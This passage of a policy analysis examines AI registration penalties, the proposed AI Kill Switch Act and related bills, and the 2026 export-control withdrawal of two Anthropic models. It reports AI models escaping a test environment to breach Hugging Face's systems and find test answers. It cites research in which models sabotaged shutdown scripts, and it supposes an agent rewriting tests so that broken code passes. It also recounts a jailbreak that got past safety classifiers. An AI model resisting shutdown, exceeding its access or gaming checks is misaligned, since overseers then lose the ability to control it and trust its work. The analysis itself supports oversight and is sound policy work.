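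A good reply in Hadfield's defense is that a model that speeds up research makes money only when the company eventually sells something. If it sells a better model, that model must be registered too, and its registration could be cancelled. The value is fully beyond the registry's reach only if the company earns it in some other way, such as by trading on financial markets or selling drugs that the model helped to discover. For a company that depends on model sales, half is probably too high an estimate of the value that is safe from cancellation. But the reply doesn't address accidents or theft during the years of internal use before a sale.

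Legislators could also require registration for systems used only internally. These systems have no customers to help with enforcement, so officials would have to rely on inspections, reports and whistleblowers.

A state-funded project is even harder to influence through market access, because a government that wants a model for its armed forces doesn't need it to make money. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of Chinese AI, reports wide agreement among experts that seemingly unlimited venture capital and government funding are among the country's main assets. Its evidence mostly predates 2019, and it adds that AI funding fell significantly that year as funders became stricter about whether start-ups were viable, so commercial prospects evidently mattered even in China. Losing foreign customers could hurt a state-backed company that sells abroad, but would have little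 effect on a military laboratory.

### Fines compared with lost sales

McKernon and colleagues propose loss of sales as the main penalty for not registering, with fines second. They would set fines as a percentage of turnover, since a fixed sum large enough to worry Google would ruin a university team. Their precedents include the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses (4.6% of its annual turnover) and the $4.3 billion that Volkswagen paid for cheating on emissions tests (about 1.9%). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4% of turnover.

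Suppose the developer in the example has an annual turnover of $10 billion and a 20% chance each year of being fined 4% of that turnover. The fine would be $400 million, so the expected cost is $80 million a year, which reduces the system's value from $30 billion to $29.2 billion. A 20% yearly chance of losing registration reduces it to $10 billion. For the same chance of a fine to reduce the value that much, the fine would have to equal a full year's turnover. A yearly chance of only about 0.3% of losing registration costs the developer as much as the 20% chance of the 4% fine.

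Even if officials cancelled registrations very rarely, developers would have more to lose from cancellation than from frequent fines. But the threat of cancellation would encourage compliance only if developers believed officials would carry it out.

Fines remain the better penalty for filing a form late or carelessly, because withdrawing the model would punish customers for a clerical error. But a fine set as a percentage of turnover, like the loss of sales, does not penalize a developer with no turnover. A fixed daily fine, which McKernon and colleagues also allow, would at least cost such a developer something.

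### Small firms and incumbents

The objection that regulation favours large companies is weak at the frontier, at least where the only burden is paperwork. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. The Act requires far more than Hadfield's registry would, yet €400,000 is only about 0.25% of the $174 million that computing for a training run at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would cost on the earlier assumptions. The main barrier for start-ups is the cost of training, which the *International AI Safety Report* gives as a reason many seek a larger partner or buyer.

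The objection is much stronger for specialised models. The 2024 design would also require registration of a biology model trained with about $174,000 of computing, and compliance at €400,000 would cost more than twice as much as the training. Hadfield says disclosure should not be a major burden on developers of any size. The form would have to be much shorter than the one McKernon and colleagues drew up to meet that standard for a university laboratory.

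A start-up may suffer more from the risk of cancellation than from the paperwork. Suppose its investors want a 20% return because start-ups often fail. With no risk of cancellation, the system would be worth $15 billion, exactly what it costs. The 2% risk that even a safe system faces reduces its value to $13.6 billion, so the investors refuse. An established company whose investors accept 10% still gains $10 billion despite that risk. It probably has older models to sell during a suspension, while a start-up with one product would have no income. Legislators could reduce this advantage by keeping the grounds for cancellation narrow and letting a developer restore its registration once it has fixed the problem.

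### Reasons to conceal

McKernon and colleagues accept that developers have reasons to avoid reporting, including the time it takes and the prospect of further regulation. A power to cancel registrations gives them a much stronger reason. Suppose a developer discovers a danger in a model that officials consider safe. If reporting the danger raises the yearly risk of cancellation from 2% to 20%, it costs the developer $15 billion. Concealing the danger is cheaper unless the chance of being caught and losing the registration for it adds at least 18 percentage points to the yearly risk.

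The result changes if officials treat a reported danger differently from a hidden one. Suppose they suspend a model for three months when its developer reports a fault, so that the developer can fix it, but cancel the registration permanently if they find that the developer hid one. The suspension costs the developer $750 million in lost earnings. Leaving aside the cost of the repair, reporting the fault is then more profitable on average than hiding it if the yearly chance of being caught is above about 0.4%. Whistleblower protections like California's could plausibly make detection that likely, but a developer can still avoid the choice by not running the test that would reveal the fault.

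In Hadfield's example, one developer's report of a fault leads officials to suspend its rivals' untested models. If officials did this, a developer that had already fixed the fault in its own model would gain customers by reporting it. That incentive would encourage safety research, but also exaggerated warnings about faults that only rivals are likely to have.

### Moving abroad

Companies also warn that strict rules will send AI development elsewhere. Hadfield's registry covers foreign developers too, so a developer that left could escape it only by also giving up its customers in the country. The size of the market therefore matters. A country that accounts for 3% of the system's value can reduce that value by only $0.6 billion, even with a 20% risk of cancellation, so a developer that found the registry troublesome might stop selling there. At that level of risk, the countries with registries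 would need to account for more than three-quarters of the system's value to push it below the $15 billion cost.

Foreign rivals could gain even if no developer relocates. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and expand faster, as Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause*. Sales in their home markets would give those competitors a protected income that an American developer might lack.

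Some companies may prefer to stay in a market and work around the legal definitions. Yew and colleagues describe ways to do this under the EU AI Act, such as minimising a system's links to the European market or adding a human who approves whatever the machine suggests. They found little documentation of such behaviour so far, because the law is new, so they rely largely on older cases. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the legal definition. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. An AI registry that exempted internal research would give developers a similar reason to describe commercial work as research.

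## Emergency orders to shut down a deployed system

An emergency order requires the company running an AI system to slow it down, restrict it or shut it off, whereas deregistration stops a system by taking away its customers. Congress has never passed a law authorizing orders to shut down AI systems, so the Commerce Department used export controls when it wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. A month later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to authorize such orders.

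### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency.

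#### Which systems and companies it covers

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The FLOP threshold rises as computing gets cheaper, as it does under the cost test in California's SB 1047. The department could correct for this when it updates its definitions, which it would have to do every year.

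The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The federal bill counts only revenue "from such technology", whereas New York's RAISE Act counts all of a developer's revenue. Read literally, the federal wording delays coverage of every new model. If a model went on sale in February 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, its developer would not need to be able to shut it down until January 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. By then, a successor may already have replaced it. The department could close this gap by treating a whole product line, such as ChatGPT, as one technology.

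The bill does not cover a developer that publishes its model's weights and runs no service, but it may cover a cloud company that hosts someone else's model, if the hosting brings in enough money.

#### What companies must be able to do

A covered company must be able to stop the system from processing queries, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must consider a graduated scheme with milder steps: slowing the system, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The text obliges the department only to consider these steps, although Anadolu Agency's summary presents some of them as requirements. If the final rules left them out, a company might have no way to disable a model's ability to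 run code without also cutting off people who use the model to translate letters.

The rules are due 90 days after enactment. Voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are due after 180 days, so companies might have to comply for three months before the government publishes them.

#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

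- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

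The last kind is very broad because it requires no harm. A programming agent that is supposed to repair software, but instead rewrites the tests so that the broken version passes, arguably meets the definition. Only the requirement that an order be "proportionate" would stop an official from shutting down a popular model over such behavior.

In another respect, the list is too narrow. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text lets the Secretary act only after an incident has happened. Suppose a company learns that a model it sells can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If nobody has died, the model has hidden nothing, and it is doing what its users ask, the Secretary could not order anything. Hadfield designed deregistration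 for this kind of discovery.

#### From the order to the courts

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their consent. Once the order is issued, the company must carry it out as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users and operators where possible how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and lets the company restore the system later. Officials must verify compliance through an audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary must report to Congress.

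A company has 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order remains in force meanwhile. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that loses these appeals must wait for the Secretary to decide that the emergency is over.

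Breaking the ordinary duties could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would ruin the smallest covered company, which might earn $1.4 million a day, but it is less of a threat to the largest. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October 2026, or $222 million a day, so any model that brings in more than 9% of that earns more each day than the maximum fine. The department can also ask the Attorney General to sue. A judge could then presumably order the shutdown and hold anyone who refused in contempt, which executives might fear more than the fine.

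#### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9917 is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By 5 October, ten more members had joined Moran as cosponsors, only one of them a Republican, according to PolicyRisk. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it does not pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

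The next Congress will be somewhat friendlier to such legislation. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and will be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

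### The Hugging Face incident

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

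The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. This suggests that the bill was not a knee-jerk reaction to this one incident, despite the concerns reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The timing may also explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

OpenAI was still testing one of the two models internally. It had not offered the model to anyone outside the company or earned anything from it, so the model fails two of the tests for coverage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes it as a pre-release model, while Roll Call mentions only one unreleased model. Whether or not it had been released, it had no revenue in 2025, so on a literal reading of the revenue test it isn't covered either.

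The bill also has an exclusion for testing, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical incident would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast and Anadolu Agency read the text similarly. A government lawyer could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and models inside another company's live systems have left any such environment. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

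The exclusion has a good reason behind it, because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. To cover a case like this one, legislators could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system affects computers outside the test. They would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models at companies that already qualify because of other products.

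Even then, an order might come too late to help, because an intrusion can end within hours. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while New York will require a report within 72 hours. The emergency power would be more useful when a company refuses to deal with a continuing danger, whereas OpenAI had strong reasons to stop its own runaway test.

### Other bills, and the EU's recall power

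Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch but would let the company, rather than the government, decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate reaching into search engines and medicine, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

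The Senate has not voted the bill down, although headlines about a "block" may give that impression. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kennedy's approach would help when a company wants to stop its system and can't, but not when it could stop the system and prefers to keep selling it.

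The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, goes further than Lieu's bill because it covers AI development as well as use. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. According to WLRN, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and disobedience could bring civil or criminal penalties. No deaths would have to occur first, and on that description the power could cover a model still in testing. Developers would also have to publish information about frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

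In exchange, states would lose much of their authority. As introduced, the bill would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told reporters that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If that includes New York's registration duty, the country would lose its only register of frontier developers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a different version that would keep state laws where they are more protective, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for it. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing there in November.

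The oldest of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could deploy such a system unless its developer took part in the programme as required. Legisletter's *S. 2938* adds that "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system, which Lieu's bill largely does not cover, and that violations would cost $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would keep systems off the market if their developers did not comply, but it would do little about a danger that emerged after deployment in a system whose developer had followed the rules. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and WTFVote's *Artificial Intelligence Risk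 Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action.

Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

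The European Union already has a power of this kind. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can evaluate the model first, through an API or by examining its source code. It may also open talks with the developer and, if the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, make that promise binding instead of requesting one of these measures. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as it can for a failure to notify.

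Three percent of $81 billion in revenue is about $2.4 billion. The maximum daily fine under Lieu's bill would reach that amount after about four months. The European power is also broader because it requires no prior incident and has no revenue test. But its procedures are better suited to a months-long disagreement than to an emergency that lasts hours.

| Measure | Who decides on a stop | When they may act | Status in early December 2026 |
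|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company | When the company chooses | Paul blocked fast passage in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; a revised version has no text |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody; the law itself bars deployment | Before deployment, if the developer does not take part in testing | In a Senate committee |
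| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

### Whether a mandate would lower safety

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that a mandatory switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet only the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer.

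This objection would be stronger if companies were visibly competing on how well they can shut down their systems. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. These organisations mostly use AI rather than develop it, so the figure is little guide to OpenAI or Google, but it gives no sign that the market is solving the problem.

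Thierer has a better case against the particular minimum in Lieu's bill. A company must "maintain a technical capability", but the bill does not require it to test that capability. The bill also forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault might therefore owe no penalty if it repaired the switch in time. The department could make the minimum worthwhile by using its rules to require regular drills, in which a company has to shut down a working copy of its system within a set time while an inspector watches.

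Thierer also worries about foreign competition and compares the bill to the years of approvals he blames for America's weak commercial drone industry. The comparison is not very good, because drone makers had to wait for permission, while Lieu's bill would let a developer release a model without asking anyone. The bill also covers foreign companies, though a fine is hard to collect from a firm with no assets in the United States.

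His warning about abuse deserves more attention. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend particular users the Secretary considers likely to break the law, or even just the company's terms of service. This power is surprising in a bill about AI systems escaping human control, and Congress could remove it without weakening the shutdown power. Congress could also make every order expire after two weeks unless a court extends it.

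### Copies on many machines

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said.

This is true of AI in general but much less true of the systems the bill covers. On the assumptions used earlier for open weights, a single copy of a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 data-centre chips, so nobody runs one on a phone. A phone app that uses a frontier model usually sends queries to a data centre, and it gets no answers once the developer stops the model there.

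Copies held by other companies are a more practical difficulty. If a developer also sells its model through two cloud companies, it can fully carry out a shutdown order only if its contracts let it stop their copies. Otherwise the Secretary would have to send orders to the cloud companies, which the bill allows only if each earns $500 million from the model. It would be simpler to require developers to keep a list of everyone who holds their weights and to write the power to stop those copies into every hosting contract.

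Neither rule would help if weights were stolen or if a system had copied itself onto machines without their owners' knowledge. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would address part of this problem. It would have a federal standards agency write guidance on how organisations can find the agents running in their own networks, identify who built them and stop them, according to WLRN and *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office.

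### Services that depend on the model

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight and do economic harm if officials ordered it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are most at risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

They advise listing every process that relies on a model, keeping a fallback for the important ones and avoiding dependence on a single supplier. This works well when one company's supplier fails, but less well when thousands of companies turn to the same alternatives at once. Suppose officials shut down a model that handles 40% of all queries in a market, and its rivals, which handle the other 60%, have spare capacity equal to 10% of their current load. The rivals can take on extra queries equal to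 6% of the market, or 15% of what the shut-down model was handling. To take on all of it, they would need spare capacity equal to two-thirds of their current load, and no company keeps that many expensive chips idle.

The graduated measures in Lieu's bill are a partial answer. Officials could have the company disable the dangerous capability, or reduce use over several days while customers move to other systems. They could also have it return to an earlier version, which would need no spare capacity elsewhere but would work only if that version lacked the fault. The department must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill doesn't require it to do so again when it issues an order. Even so, an order that cut power to hospitals would be hard to defend as proportionate.

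The expected disruption also affects whether anyone would use the power. The more an economy depends on one model, the more evidence a Secretary will want before shutting it down, and the longer the danger will continue. Requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to have tested fallbacks would therefore make an order more credible as well as less harmful.

### Systems that resist shutdown

Semafor objects that the system itself might interfere with a shutdown. Capable models can account for the possibility that someone might switch them off, and researchers have already observed them trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the off switch.

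Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would allow a shutdown before they had finished a task in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, 2025). The researchers gave each model simple mathematics problems and the ability to run commands on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or alter the script and carry on.

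In an early round, the researchers explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, and a smaller OpenAI model, codex-mini, did so in 12. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models never or rarely resisted, while the worst combination of model and instructions produced sabotage in 97% of runs. The wording and position of the instructions both mattered a great deal. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers set a model's basic rules.

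Developers train models heavily to finish tasks, so these models may have treated the shutdown script as an obstacle to finishing the last problem. The experiment doesn't show that they wanted to survive, but the motive makes little difference to an emergency order. Even a 7% rate of sabotage is a concern, because a popular model runs as many copies at once. If 20 copies each had an independent 7% chance of sabotaging a shutdown, the chance that at least one would do it would be 77%.

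But the test also made resistance easy, because the script was on the computer the model was using and the model had permission to change it. A company stops inference from outside, by telling its servers to stop running the model, so the model has no shutdown script within reach to edit. Developers can preserve this separation by keeping the shutdown controls on machines that AI agents aren't allowed to access, but this will get harder as they let agents run more of their own data centres.

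Lieu's bill treats a system's sabotage of a shutdown or concealment from monitoring as grounds for an order. But if the system has disabled its developer's switch, another order to the developer achieves nothing. A cloud company or data centre owner may then have to cut the power or network connection, and the bill doesn't necessarily cover them. An emergency law for this case would have to let officials give orders to them as well.

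## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, for the first time, the US government forced a frontier developer to take models off the market. No statute covered AI shutdowns, so the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone that night, and Fable 5 came back 19 days later.

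### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not get anything dangerous.

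Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

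At 1 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic didn't do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

### What the letter required

An export control bars a company from sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Normally an exporter checks whether the rules require a licence for its product and destination. If they do, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

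The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An American firm may therefore need a licence to show a design to a foreign engineer in the same office.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing privately to a single company. This letter, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

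Lutnick's letter was far broader. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered many of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

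### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French citizen working in Chicago on a temporary visa counted as foreign. Business customers made the problem harder because their software sends queries through the API, and Anthropic can't see which employee or client is behind each one. A customer's internal tools may also pass on requests from foreign staff automatically (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

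Lutnick apparently intended the shutdown. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that evening after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

According to that account, the government used a rule about foreigners to cause a withdrawal that the rule didn't require. This may not work again, because a developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans.

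### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes a fuller account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Another official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

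The order may have had a further reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

The government's case rests on more than the damage Amazon's particular technique could do. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release. If one company could get past the safeguards within days, officials had reason to worry that others would too. They could not take back anything a foreign intelligence service learned in the meantime. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos, which would explain why the department did not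 act against them.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that probably no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

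Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its own tests, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. The government has published no technical evidence for its view. This jailbreak looks minor based on the public evidence, though that doesn't settle whether the safeguards as a whole were strong enough.

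The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling only models that add to what an adversary can already do and controlling any model with a sensitive ability. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work as Fable 5, restricting Fable 5 achieves little under the first test, but the comparison is irrelevant under the second. The second is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what other models can do. It is also much broader, since nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. The department had not published a standard specifying which test applied.

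### What changed before access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official, they hoped to show that the company had already solved the problem. The federal testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further fixes.

The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". The change made Fable 5 less useful for a time, because the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead.

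A 99% block rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic says that the little that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

The department restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).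 On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks they "now presented". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government tests. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work together on standards and releases. But neither side has said which promises were conditions for lifting the controls, so another developer in the same position would have to guess which ones it needed to make.

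One result of the shutdown is that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could make later decisions easier to predict. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A registry with the power to suspend models would need something similar, so that developers could tell in advance which faults would make them lose their registration.

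### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick could demand a licence only if letting someone use the models counted as exporting something. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, identifies three things the government might treat as the export.

| Possible export | Who would need to be licensed or blocked | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff with access to the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
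| Dangerous answers, such as help with building controlled cyber tools | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter restricts the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its controls |

The weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because they are the technology itself. But controlling only the weights would have let the public keep using Fable 5. To prevent that, the department needed the broadest reading, under which any use is an export, but this reading has the least support. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. The opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).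 In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none.

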